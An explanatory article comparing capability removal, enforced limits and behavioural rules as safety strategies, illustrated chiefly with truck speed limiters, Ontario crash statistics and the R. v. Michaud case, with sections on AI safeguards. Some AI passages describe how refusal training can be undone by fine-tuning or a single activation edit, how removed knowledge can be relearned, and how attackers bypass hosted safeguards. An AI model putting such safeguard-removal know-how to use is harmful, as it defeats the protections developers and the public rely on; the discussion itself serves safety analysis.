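# Removing capabilities versus restricting behaviour as a safety strategy for AI

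## Three ways to prevent a dangerous use

People who build or regulate a powerful machine can try to prevent a harmful use in three ways. They can remove the machine's ability to do the harmful thing, keep the ability but block it with a device, or leave the machine as it is and forbid the use. Developers of artificial intelligence face this choice with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model with enough knowledge of biology or computer security to be useful may also have enough to help someone do serious damage. Vehicle makers and governments have faced the same choice about speeding for much longer.

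Three cars are on a road with a speed limit of 65 mph. The first has an engine too weak to exceed 65. The second has a strong engine and a limiter that keeps it from going faster than 65. The third has the same strong engine but no limiter, and the state tells its driver not to exceed 65 and fines drivers who do.

All three cars may normally travel at the same speed, but they differ when somebody tries to go faster. The weak car would need a different engine, however hard its driver presses the pedal. This is **capability removal**, which makes the system unable to do something even if every restriction is lifted. The car with the governor has an **enforced limit**, a device or program that blocks a capability the system still has. Disconnecting the governor restores the car's full speed at once. The driver of the last car is under a **behavioural restriction**, a rule against using a capability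 that stays intact, and can break it by pressing the pedal. In AI, the restriction can also be a disposition that the developer has trained into the system.

A capability is something a system can do when someone tries to get it to, whether or not it normally does. A car that has never gone above 60 but could do 120 has the capability to do 120. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because a model that declines to answer a question can look much like a model that doesn't know the answer.

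### A governor leaves the engine alone

The speed governor is the usual example of a removed capability, but it's misleading because it removes the higher speeds only for a driver with no tools and no access to the settings. The vehicle's owner can still change the limit. *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (Cheng, 2006) mentions a large American trucking company that changed the governors on its trucks from 62 mph to 59 mph. The engines stayed the same, and the company could have raised the limit instead.

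Cheng points out that manufacturers already fit speed governors to ordinary cars, but set them very high because their purpose is to keep the tires from bursting. He gives 137 mph for a BMW M3 and 109 mph for a Buick Riviera. He proposes that the law lower these settings to the highest speed limit of any state. He concedes that owners could disconnect the governor, but thinks this a minor worry because most drivers lack the skill and a legislature could make tampering void the warranty.

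He was more bothered that a governor with one fixed setting can't adjust to circumstances. On a two-lane road with a limit of 55, a driver stuck behind a car doing 48 may need to exceed 55 for a few seconds to pass safely, and a driver in an emergency may need to exceed it for longer. Cheng suggested an emergency switch that would disable the governor and alert the police. Such a switch is an override, a built-in way for the user to exceed a limit temporarily. An override only works in a car with power in reserve, so removing the capability, as in the weak car, rules out legitimate exceptions along with abuse.

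### Older versions of the distinction

Cheng wrote about law in general. Legislatures usually respond to unwanted conduct by forbidding it and punishing the people who are caught, a method he calls "fiat". He wanted them to use more "structure", meaning arrangements that make the conduct harder or less rewarding in advance. His example is a post office that collects outgoing letters in open wicker baskets, from which nosy neighbours steal and read them. Under fiat, the police watch a few baskets and the courts severely punish the thieves who are caught. Under structure, the legislature requires steel boxes with hinged openings, and hardly anyone tries to steal the letters.

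Cheng then divides structural measures into those that make offenders easier to catch and those that prevent the offence. A speed camera does the first, but the driver can still speed. A governor does the second, leaving the driver, in Cheng's phrase, "not being able to do it at all". Both have an advantage over a bare prohibition, which depends on enforcement that is sparse for common, minor offences. Cheng cites research in which punishment had some deterrent effect when its probability was 50 percent and almost none at 10 percent. Cameras can make punishment much more likely. In British Columbia, the share of drivers who sped near camera stations fell from 66 to 40 percent.

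Cheng thought the law against mail theft was still needed alongside steel mailboxes, because a thief with an acetylene torch will get through. There are few such thieves, so the police can pursue them. He also worried that people kept within the limit by a machine in one place may stop policing themselves where there is no machine, and he left that question open for research.

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, ranks workplace safety measures, starting with eliminating the hazard, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and protective equipment. Elimination corresponds to removing a capability, a barrier to an enforced limit, and a work rule to a behavioural restriction. The first three measures rank higher because they work without much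 human action, whereas administrative controls and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and supervisors. CDC adds that elimination is often simplest and cheapest at the design stage and can be very hard to introduce into an existing process. It also says that a good engineering control is one users cannot modify, a standard that a governor the owner can reset does not meet.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave elimination its slogan in *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978). His industry usually accepted large stocks of toxic or flammable material and added safety systems around them. Kletz asked whether plants needed the stocks at all. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* applies this question to the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which an Indian pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. The plant made the chemical as an intermediate step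 in producing pesticide and stored it for convenience. If the plant had used it as soon as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

Kletz's principle is easy to apply to Bhopal because the stored chemical was not essential. It is harder to apply to petrol, which is both useful and dangerous because it burns. Kletz accepted that safer alternatives might often prove impossible. Knowledge can pose the same problem because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, what a vaccine researcher must know about a virus overlaps with what an attacker would like to know.

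The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a related distinction to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. According to the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, motivation selection works on an AI's goals, while capability control restricts what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, says capability control includes boxing (reducing contact with the outside world), incentives, stunting (limiting the system's abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). Of these, only stunting comes close to capability removal. Boxing is an enforced limit, and incentives leave the system's abilities unchanged.

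Bostrom saw that stunting a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful is difficult. Withholding information may also be less effective than it seems, because a strong system could infer a lot from a little. The reading-group guide raises the further objection that capability control as a whole may help only temporarily, until someone less careful builds an unconstrained system that overtakes the controlled one.

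### What an AI model consists of

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Models range from tens of millions of weights to many billions. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or programming comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage of training that adjusts the model further, for instance by turning a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

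Refusal training is a use of fine-tuning in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, until it routinely declines similar ones. This restricts behaviour, but unlike a traffic law, which acts on the driver and leaves the car unchanged, it changes the model itself. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the knowledge it is meant to keep the model from sharing.

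Anyone who can change a model's weights can remove its habit of refusing while keeping its dangerous knowledge. Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, explain in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that this takes only a small fine-tuning run or a single edit that suppresses one direction in the model's internal activity. They wanted to know whether deleting the knowledge itself would leave such an attacker with little to recover.

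Who can change a model's weights depends on how the developer releases it. Users of a hosted model reach it only through its provider, who keeps the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot control what happens to them after that. Safeguards that need the provider's servers therefore do not work on a downloaded model. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability.

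### Where a limit can sit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards in a way that fits the car example fairly well. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) separates capability limitation, which aims to keep a model from having dangerous knowledge or abilities, from behavioural alignment, which shapes the model's responses so that users do not draw those abilities out. The Forum also has categories for detecting and intervening in misuse and for controlling access. To work out who can undo a limit, though, it helps to ask where the limit physically sits, and there are four main places.

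The earliest way to prevent a dangerous use is data filtering, in which the developer leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the capability does not form. This is Kletz's approach to chemical safety, where the plant never makes the hazardous stock.

Developers can also change the weights of an existing model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) states the goal as forgetting the target while performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. Refusal training also changes the weights, so a change to the weights may remove a capability or only restrict its use, and it can be hard to tell which by chatting with the model.

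A provider can also put the limit in the software around the model, using a filter that reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The model itself remains as capable as before, so this method is the most similar to the speed governor. The filter works for as long as the provider runs it.

Finally, people can limit a model's permissions. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Each tool or permission gives it an affordance, which is an action it can take because of what people have connected it to. A model without access to a bank account cannot move money, however well it understands banking. The account holder can grant access at any time, so this too is an enforced limit.

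Even a successful removal may not last. The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone can restore dual-use knowledge by fine-tuning the model on it, which is called relearning, or by supplying it while the model is in use, for instance by pasting a technical document into the conversation. Barez and colleagues add that a model that has lost one particular chemical synthesis route may, without outside help, piece together the same capability from the harmless chemistry it kept. They therefore think unlearning is much better suited to deleting specific records, such as personal data, than to controlling capabilities.

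The International AI Safety Report describes a growing practice of defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one matters less.

### A test for comparing limits

To compare a governor with a filtered data set, one needs a common measure. Proud and Fram wrote theirs for edits to open-weight models, and it carries over to trucks with small changes. Call the system S₀ before anyone limits it and S afterwards. The limit passes if two conditions hold:

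$$U(S_0) - U(S) \le \varepsilon$$

$$\max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} D_f(a(S)) \le \tau$$

Useful performance falls by at most ε (epsilon), and dangerous performance stays at or below a threshold τ (tau) even after the best attack within budget B.

Suppose a haulage firm has a truck that can do 80 mph.

- **U** is useful performance, say the freight that the truck delivers in a week.
- **ε** is the largest loss of U that the firm will put up with, say 3 percent. Loss of useful abilities caused by a limit is collateral damage.
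- **D** is dangerous performance, which for the truck is its top speed, and **τ** is the highest acceptable value, say 65 mph.
- **B** is what an attacker can spend in money, time, skill and equipment. **A(B)** is the set of all attacks that this budget can buy, and **a** is one of them, such as unplugging the governor.
- **F** is the set of ways to measure the danger, and **f** is one of them. A truck that stays at 65 on a level track may go faster on a long descent. A model can likewise fail a direct question and still pick the right answer from a list.

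The word "max" means that the limit must hold for the worst combination of attack and measurement, so a good average is not enough. Proud and Fram also require the test to run the weights at the numerical precision people will use, because rounding can erase small changes. For the truck, this means testing the vehicle the customer will drive rather than the prototype.

In the truck example, a weak engine meets the speed condition unless B is large enough to pay for another engine, but a fully loaded truck would climb hills very slowly and might well lose more than 3 percent of its deliveries. A governor would probably reduce deliveries much less. It stops a driver without tools from speeding, but not an owner who can change the setting. A company rule against speeding fails even at a budget of zero, since the driver only has to press the pedal.

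That last verdict on rules is deliberately harsh. The test measures what happens when someone attempts the dangerous use, not how many people attempt it or how often. Many drivers simply obey a speed limit, so a rule that fails the test can still prevent many crashes.

The test also makes removal a matter of degree. A limit's durability is the amount of effort, B, needed to make the speed condition, or its AI equivalent, fail. No limit survives an infinite B, since a haulier with enough money can always buy a faster truck. As Proud and Fram observe, an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so the practical aim of any change to the weights is to make recovery difficult while preserving closely related useful skills. Calling a capability "removed" means claiming that recovering it would take about as much effort as building it from scratch.

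The result then depends on whose budget counts. For a governor, it might be the budget of an employed driver or of a firm with its own mechanics. For a hosted model, the attacker may need only a keyboard and some patience. The International AI Safety Report summarised tests in 2025 in which skilled attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. For an open-weight model, the attacker already has the weights, and B is whatever that person can spend on computers and training data.

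## Speed limiters on heavy trucks

Speed limiters on heavy trucks are an enforced limit with a long record of everyday use. Governments have required them since 1990, police record truck crashes, and inspectors check the devices at the roadside. Slowing trucks down matters because they can weigh 20 to 30 times as much as a car. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018), a study by the province's transport ministry, found that about one in five road deaths in Ontario involves a large truck.

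### A setting in the engine computer

A small computer called an electronic control module manages nearly every truck engine built in North America since the mid-1990s. The speed limiter is a setting in this computer, not a separate part. It has no effect below the set speed. According to *Requirement regarding speed limiters*, a leaflet for truck operators from the Ministère des Transports du Québec, the module restricts fuel injection at the set speed, and the truck goes no faster even if the driver floors the pedal. The limiter doesn't apply the brakes, so a truck can still exceed the set speed downhill.

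The module has no direct measure of road speed. A sensor counts the turns of the shaft that comes out of the gearbox, and the module works out the speed from facts about the truck that somebody has entered:

$$v = \frac{2\pi r n}{g}$$

Here *n* is the number of shaft turns per second, *g* is the number of shaft turns for each turn of the wheels (the rear axle ratio), and *r* is the rolling radius of the tires. If *r* is 0.5 metres and *g* is 3.5, a truck whose shaft turns 32.5 times a second is travelling at 29.2 metres per second, or 105 km/h.

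The truck comes with a password that gives the owner access to the speed limiter's settings. A manufacturer, dealer, mechanic or owner can then plug a device into a port and change the limit in a few minutes. *Speed Limiters* (Clarke 2007), a reply from the head of the Truck Manufacturers Association to questions from the Canadian government, put the cost of the software and hardware at around $1,100. Some engines also have an override that lets the owner reward drivers who save fuel with a higher top speed.

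### The mandates

| Where | From | Vehicles | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1990 | New trucks over 12 tonnes and buses over 5 tonnes | 100 km/h |
| European Union, Directive 92/6/EEC | 1992 | Trucks over 12 tonnes and buses over 10 tonnes | 90 km/h for trucks, 100 km/h for buses |
| European Union, Directive 2002/85/EC | 2002 | Extension to trucks over 3.5 tonnes and smaller buses | As in 1992 |
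| Ontario and Quebec | 2009 | Most trucks built after 1994 with a rated loaded weight of 11,794 kg or more | 105 km/h (65 mph) |

By 2008, 33 countries had laws requiring speed limiters on heavy trucks, according to Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*, a comparison of Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom published that year. Neither Australia nor the European Commission had done research beforehand to show that limiters would work. British Columbia now enforces a limiter rule too, according to J. J. Keller's *Speed limiters*, a guide for trucking companies, and American regulators proposed a national rule in 2016.

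The limit on Quebec's highways is 100 km/h, so a truck with its limiter set to 105 can still speed slightly. The Ministère des Transports du Québec chose 105 to match other parts of North America, and because the extra 5 km/h can help a driver pass a slower vehicle safely. Operators may switch the limiter off when they drive somewhere that doesn't require one, but must switch it back on when they return. According to the ministry's *Speed Limiter Control Measure*, the province began fining offenders $350 to $1,050 after a six-month transition.

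The Canadian laws changed little for most trucks. Transport Canada's *Summary Report* estimated that 77 percent of heavy trucks in North America already used limiters, set at 105 km/h on average, mainly because their owners wanted to save fuel and avoid crashes. The mandate therefore mostly affected the rest, which belonged largely to small firms and self-employed drivers.

### Ontario before and after

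Plonka and colleagues compared police-reported collisions in 2006–2008 with those in 2010–2012. They left out 2009 because the province spent the first half of that year educating drivers instead of charging them.

A simple count of speeding collisions could mislead, because a recession, for instance, takes trucks off the road and reduces collisions of every kind. The researchers had no figures for distance travelled. Instead, they took all the drivers to whom police had attributed some fault, such as following too closely or failing to yield, and worked out what share of them the police had coded as "speed too fast". If trucks simply drove less, all these faults should become rarer together and the share should stay about the same. Drivers of all other vehicles served as the comparison group. On roads with a limit of 100 km/h, the figures were:

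| Drivers at fault for speeding, out of all at fault | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Large trucks | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
| Other vehicles | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |

The ministry's headline figure was a fall of 72.7 percent for truck drivers, which is 0.8 divided by 1.1. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Speed Limiters Improve Highway Safety in Ontario* (2017) reported it as "a whopping 73%" drop in speed-related collisions. But the share for other drivers also fell, by about 30 percent, and nobody had required limiters on their vehicles. To separate the two changes, Plonka and colleagues used a Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts of rare events. In outline, their model was:

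$$\ln E(S) = \ln F + a + bP + cT + dPT$$

*E(S)* is the expected number of drivers at fault for speeding, and *F* is the number at fault for anything. *P* is 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, and *T* is 1 for trucks and 0 for other vehicles. The factor *e^b* is the change that both groups shared, estimated at 0.694, and *e^d* is the extra change for trucks, estimated at 0.390. Their product, 0.27, is the whole change in the truck drivers' share. Limiters can account for only the second factor, a fall of 61 percent.

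That is still a large relative effect, but it involves very few drivers. In absolute terms, the truck drivers' share fell by 0.8 percentage points, less than the 1.1 points for other drivers, who started from a higher level. If truck drivers had followed the general trend, about 28 of them would have been at fault for speeding in 2010–2012. The police recorded 11, which is 17 fewer. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few cases. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the four counts in the table, runs from a 24 percent fall to an 80 percent fall.

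Drivers who lose time on the highway might try to make it up elsewhere. Plonka and colleagues cite an American survey in which 88 percent of fleet safety managers believed that their drivers did this. A limiter set at 105 km/h still allows speeding on a road with a limit of 80. But on Ontario's 80 km/h roads, the share of at-fault truck drivers who were speeding also fell, from 1.37 to 0.56 percent, while the share for other drivers fell from 2.73 to 2.37 percent. In the regression, the extra fall for trucks was an estimated 53 percent, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.051).

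This is reassuring about compensation, but it casts some doubt on the main result. On an 80 km/h road the limiter can stop only the most extreme speeding, so it should have had much less effect there. If speeding collisions fell by nearly as much on both kinds of road, something else may have been slowing truck drivers, such as fuel prices or stricter employers. Only nine truck drivers were at fault for speeding on the slower roads in the later period, so the counts are too low to settle the matter.

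Critics of the law also feared that faster cars would hit speed-limited trucks from behind. One driver made this argument in court, without lasting success. Among trucks in collisions on 100 km/h roads, the proportion hit from behind by another vehicle rose only slightly, from 10.03 to 10.47 percent, while the proportion for other vehicles rose from 18.6 to 21.3 percent.

Plonka and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison group was poor. Most of the "other vehicles" were passenger cars, whose drivers don't spend long working days on the road in all weathers. Buses, lighter trucks and trucks from before 1995 would have made a better match, since the law exempted them, but they had too few collisions to analyse. The researchers also couldn't check whether car drivers took more risks to get past slow trucks.

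More direct evidence that limiters hold speeds down comes from Ontario, where officers with speed guns measured 1,139 large trucks and 47 large buses on the main highways in the winter of 2015–16. About 20 percent of the trucks were going faster than 105 km/h, compared with 92 percent of the buses. The most common speed was 105 km/h for trucks and 112 km/h for buses. The officers didn't choose the vehicles at random and measured few buses, but the gap is wide.

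### Companies that chose limiters

Limiters were voluntary in the United States, so researchers could compare companies that used them with companies that didn't, instead of comparing years. *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012) used 2007–2009 crash records from 20 trucking companies, of which 14 limited all their trucks and 6 limited none. The records covered 15,866 crashes and 138,075 truck-years, where a truck-year is one truck in service for one year. Summaries of the study often report the truck-years as 138,000 trucks, which counts many trucks two or three times. The Ontario ministry cites this research under the name of Jeffrey Hickman, another of its authors.

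The records didn't include each truck's speed, so reviewers read every file and picked out the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. They did not know which companies used limiters. To count, a crash had to happen on a highway with a speed limit of at least 60 mph and be of a suitable type, such as a truck running into the vehicle ahead. The reviewers excluded crashes they could attribute to ice, a burst tire, a sleeping driver or bumper-to-bumper traffic. About 15 percent of all crashes met these criteria.

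| Crashes per 100 trucks per year | With limiters | Without limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant crashes, all trucks pooled | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Relevant crashes, average across companies and years | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes, all trucks pooled | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| All crashes, average across companies and years | 11.2 | 9.1 |

Large companies dominate the pooled rates, so Hanowski and colleagues preferred the averages. By that measure, trucks with limiters had a significantly lower rate of relevant crashes (p = 0.014). In a regression that allowed for differences between companies, trucks without limiters had 1.94 times the rate of trucks with them (95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 3.49).

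Overall crash rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.645). Cama's article *Safety Benefits, Fewer Crashes Confirmed in Federal Study of Truck Speed Limiters*, in the trade paper *Transport Topics*, reported this correctly. The result is easy to get wrong because the pooled figures seem to show a clear advantage for limiters, while the averages show a slight disadvantage.

The companies chose whether to use limiters, and careful companies may be more likely to use them. Hanowski and colleagues replied that a careful company should have fewer crashes of every kind, whereas the companies with limiters had fewer only of the kind relevant to limiters. But the companies used different definitions of a crash, which weakens this reply. Some recorded only serious crashes, while others included a mirror scraped against a building. Two of the companies with limiters reported around 40 crashes per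 100 trucks per year, several times the usual rate, which raised the average for the whole group. A real difference in carefulness could easily go undetected in such data. Drivers at the companies with limiters did have significantly better government safety scores, averaging 26.8 against 49, where lower is better.

The companies also differed in trip length. All six without limiters averaged 500 miles or more per trip, while eight of the fourteen with limiters averaged less. A truck that spends more time on highways has more chances to crash on one, whatever its top speed. The companies supplied no mileage figures, so the researchers couldn't correct for this. They also couldn't adjust for trip length or type of business, because both were so closely correlated with limiter use.

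One company owned nearly half the trucks without limiters and had 486 of their 636 relevant crashes. Excluding that company lowers the group's pooled rate from 5.0 to about 2.3. Companies with lower limiter settings did not have fewer relevant crashes, although the settings ranged only from 62 to 70 mph. The study supports the view that limiters prevent some high-speed crashes, but limiters alone probably reduce such crashes by less than half.

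A spokeswoman for the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which opposes mandates, told Cama that the researchers had reversed the conclusions of a 2010 draft and thrown out information that didn't suit them.

### The British figure, and crashes beyond a limiter's reach

Transport Canada found that after more than ten years of mandates, no empirical study in Australia, Sweden or the United Kingdom had directly linked speed limiters to safer roads. Advocates often cite the United Kingdom, where the crash involvement rate of speed-limited heavy trucks fell by 26 percent between 1993 and 2005, according to a 2008 synthesis from the National Academies. British authorities thought limiters had played a significant part, but accepted that other causes might have contributed. The figure has no comparison group, and the fall averages only about 2.5 percent a year, which better vehicles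 and roads might have brought about anyway.

A highway limiter is unlikely to greatly reduce the total number of truck crashes, because relatively few happen above 65 mph. In a large American government study that Hanowski and colleagues review, driving too fast for conditions was a factor in 23 percent of the truck crashes, but almost all of those trucks were below the posted limit. A limiter set at 65 mph won't stop a driver from taking a wet bend too fast at 50. Even a limiter that followed the local speed limit would miss many such cases.

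### What the limit costs

Switching on a limiter costs almost nothing because the engine already has one, and it often saves owners money. Transport Canada cites a European Commission estimate of 3 to 11 percent in fuel savings, along with lower spending on tires, brakes and insurance.

But 81 percent of drivers in a survey by the owner-operators' association said they would rather work for a company without limiters. Pay may be one reason. All 20 companies in the American fleet study paid drivers by the mile, so a slower truck can mean less money per hour.

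Speed limiters also delay other road users. A limited truck takes a long time to overtake another that is only slightly slower, and traffic builds up behind them. British and Swedish officials both reported this problem, and the United Kingdom keeps limited trucks out of the outside lane on highways with three or more lanes.

Researchers simulated traffic for Transport Canada to see how such effects balance out, estimating crash risk from how hard each vehicle would have to brake to avoid the one ahead. Limiters set at 105 km/h improved safety when traffic flowed freely. The improvement was smaller at 110 and largest at 90. When a road was close to capacity, at 2,000 vehicles per hour in each lane, limiters could make it less safe, especially near ramps, where vehicles merge and change lanes. On a model of a real highway near Toronto, safety improved by 16 percent on average, but it improved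 in only 21 of the 30 runs.

### Tampering

Owners hold the limiter's password, so whether they tamper with it depends largely on whether they have a reason to. A company that limits its trucks to save fuel has no reason, but a self-employed driver may have one. For that driver, a compulsory limiter is in practice little more than a rule against changing a setting.

Estimates of how many people break that rule vary. Transport Canada puts the figure at 10 to 30 percent of heavy vehicles in Australia, while officials in the United Kingdom and Sweden accepted that tampering was a problem but had kept no statistics. In American surveys reviewed by the National Academies, 22 to 27 percent of respondents reported tampering, though the share of trucks may differ. Clarke, speaking for the manufacturers, did not believe tampering was common. Hanowski and colleagues thought electronic limiters had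 largely solved the problem, and described a driver who guessed the password and paid a workshop to raise the limit. The change left an electronic trail, and his employer found out.

Inspectors in Ontario check a limiter by plugging a reader into the truck, which displays the set speed and a few other values. But the module calculates road speed from stored values for the tires and axle, so the set speed matches the truck's actual top speed only if those values are correct. If the module underestimates speed by 5 percent, a truck limited to 105 km/h can reach about 110. The reader will still display a lawful 105, and so may the speedometer, which commonly relies on the same calculation. To catch the error, as Clarke explained, an inspector would need to know the correct values for that truck and then examine its tires and axle.

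A speed gun avoids the problem because it measures the truck's speed from outside. Ontario law therefore treats any truck that reaches 115 km/h as having no working limiter, whatever the reader shows. The margin above the 105 km/h limit allows for trucks that pick up speed downhill.

In a one-year pilot from August 2014, officers used both methods on 496 truck drivers from Ontario and Quebec whom they had stopped for speeding on 100 km/h highways. The reader showed a compliant setting of 105 km/h in 239 of the trucks (48.2 percent) and a higher setting in 113. It gave no reading in 138, and six drivers refused the check. Of the 239 trucks with a compliant setting, 132 had been travelling at 110 to 114 km/h, just below the speed at which the law would presume that they had no limiter.

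Plonka and colleagues treat all 239 as cases of deliberate cheating. Many probably were, but the 115 km/h threshold exists because a truck can exceed its limit on a slope even if nobody has tampered with the limiter, and 208 of the 239 were below that threshold. However, some drivers of the trucks that gave no reading may have blocked the reader.

The 48.2 percent covers only drivers whom officers had already caught speeding, so it is not the share of all truckers who tamper. Drivers with working limiters would seldom be in that group. In the winter speed survey, only about 20 percent of trucks exceeded 105 km/h. If roughly half of those had a compliant reading, around 10 percent of all trucks would be speeding despite a compliant reading. This is only a rough estimate, since the two samples covered different drivers at different times.

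Making the limiter much harder to alter would also create problems. Owners sometimes need to change the stored values, for instance when they fit tires of a different size. The Engine Manufacturers Association, in a letter published with Clarke's, objected to fixing a limit at the factory because an engine maker doesn't know which truck an engine will go into or where that truck will be driven. Clarke thought a fully tamper-proof limiter was highly unlikely.

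The remaining safeguard is enforcement, which is limited. Sweden had only 200 officers who specialised in heavy vehicles. Australia has instead tried to reduce the incentive to break the law. Under its "chain of responsibility" laws, which Hanowski and colleagues describe, a customer or shipper whose deadlines push drivers to speed can also be liable. A court can fine a company up to $50,000 plus three times what it gained from the offence.

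## Two challenges to truck limiters: a Canadian court case and the withdrawn US rule

A speed limiter works the same way whether the driver is running late or trying to avoid a crash. Truckers who oppose compulsory limiters have emphasized the second case. One argued it in court in Ontario, and thousands more put it to the US government, which in 2025 dropped its plan for a national rule.

### The case of Gene Michaud

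Gene Michaud was an Ontario trucker who drove his own vehicle. Its limiter worked but was set to 109.4 km/h instead of the legal 105. When the province charged him, he admitted the facts but challenged the law under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects security of the person. He argued that a truck unable to go faster than 105 km/h put him in danger.

Transport Topics' *Ontario Court Upholds Speed-Limiter Mandate* reports his argument that limiters were dangerous because he couldn't speed up to match traffic at ramps, pass slower vehicles promptly, or accelerate out of a jackknife, in which the trailer swings round towards the cab. Overdrive's *Ontario court to hear challenge to speed limiter law* includes his account of an incident in Indiana, where he accelerated to avoid a motorist who had lost control.

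Suppose a truck must gain 60 metres to pass another truck doing 100 km/h. This takes 43 seconds at 105 km/h and 23 seconds at 109.4 km/h. The extra speed helps much less in a sudden emergency, since in five seconds the faster truck travels only about 6 metres farther. That could still be enough to avoid a collision, and a truck with no limiter might gain more.

Three courts ruled on the case, and each reached a different view of the Charter question.

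In 2012 a justice of the peace acquitted Michaud. He found no proof that limiters made roads safer and thought the 105 km/h limit arbitrary. In a passage quoted in Today's Trucking's *Speed Limiter Debate Rolling Again in Ontario*, he wrote that Michaud "is being placed in a dangerous situation".

The province appealed. Michaud died, and his wife took his place. The Ontario Court of Justice admitted new evidence, including the American fleet study by Hanowski and colleagues, and concluded that limiters improved safety and did not violate Michaud's rights. The judge accepted the 105 km/h limit, which was the highest legal speed plus a 5 percent margin. According to York University's *A Reluctant Justification*, he thought the American study had established "a major empirical link" between limiters and crash rates. That conclusion was too strong, because the companies in the study had chosen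 whether to use limiters. The court set aside the acquittal but stayed the proceedings, so it never convicted Michaud.

His wife appealed again, in what had become a test case for the trucking industry. The Ontario Court of Appeal issued the third ruling, *R. v. Michaud*, in 2015. Justice Peter Lauwers, writing for all three judges, agreed with her that the law did infringe security of the person but upheld it.

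He reached this result in two stages because of *Bedford*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision about prostitution laws. Under *Bedford*, a court applying section 7 looks only at the person who brings the claim. A law breaches section 7 if it endangers one person in even one situation, in a way that is arbitrary or reaches further than its purpose requires, however many other people it protects. Lauwers reasoned that a driver who needs to accelerate past 105 to avoid a crash is such a person, because a law meant to improve safety makes that driver less safe.

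Courts consider the benefits to everyone else at the second stage, under section 1 of the Charter, which allows a government to justify limits on rights. Lauwers found that highway safety was an important enough goal and that limiters served it, since faster crashes are more severe. Michaud's lawyers suggested police patrols and radar guns as less harmful ways to achieve it, but Lauwers thought judges should defer to the legislature on that choice. He also thought the benefits outweighed the harm, which would arise only in a small fraction of cases.

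No court had upheld a breach of section 7 in this way before, and Lauwers made clear that he would have preferred not to find a breach. Safety rules nearly always trade one risk against another, so under *Bedford* many of them might violate someone's rights. He suggested that courts should treat safety regulation as a separate category and weigh its benefits from the start. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Gene Michaud v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2016), so the ruling stands.

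### From "used" to "needed"

The finding of a breach rested on one statistic, which *Safety, First* (2015), a post on the Canadian constitutional law blog Double Aspect, traces through the judgment. In paragraph 23, Lauwers reported a finding that "acceleration was used in fewer than two per cent of traffic conflicts" to avoid a potential crash. A traffic conflict is a near miss in which somebody has to take evasive action. By paragraph 73, this had become "acceleration to avoid collisions is needed in about 2% of traffic conflicts".

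These are different claims. As the blog's author objected, a driver who accelerated out of trouble might have managed just as well by braking. The court also didn't know how fast the vehicles were going. A limiter set at 105 km/h wouldn't stop a driver from speeding up from 70 to 85 to avoid a crash.

The share of conflicts in which the limiter does harm is therefore a product of three numbers:

$$p = p_{\text{used}} \times p_{\text{needed}} \times p_{\text{above 105}}$$

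The first is the share of conflicts in which the driver accelerated, at most 0.02. The second is the share of those in which only accelerating would have worked, and the third is the share of that group in which the truck had to exceed 105 km/h. Nobody measured the last two. If they were, say, one half and one tenth, the limiter would do harm in one conflict in a thousand. The figure could also be too low, since it leaves out drivers who needed to accelerate but couldn't.

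The mistake, if it was one, probably didn't change who won. Under *Bedford*, any real case of danger is enough for a breach, so the size of the figure hardly mattered at the first stage, and a smaller figure would have made the law easier to justify at the second. The blogger doubted that there was a breach at all. He thought statistical guesswork shouldn't establish a violation of anyone's rights, and noted that the court's analysis didn't mention Michaud's own accounts of what had happened to him.

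### Punishing a breach or making it impossible

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it operates before any harm, as a limiter does, and *ex post* if it operates afterwards, as a speeding ticket does. Ontario's law combines the two by requiring limiters and fining anyone who alters them.

Global Compliance News' *Canada Judicial Recognition of Risk Assessment R v Michaud* (2015) quotes the main passages on this choice. One of its writers also co-wrote a book that the court cited. Lauwers saw good reason to prefer prevention where lives are at stake and scientists are unsure how large the risk is. He acknowledged the problem that prevention is over-inclusive, meaning the rule also catches conduct it has no reason to stop. He wrote that this problem would not arise if the legislature had simply penalised truckers who speed.

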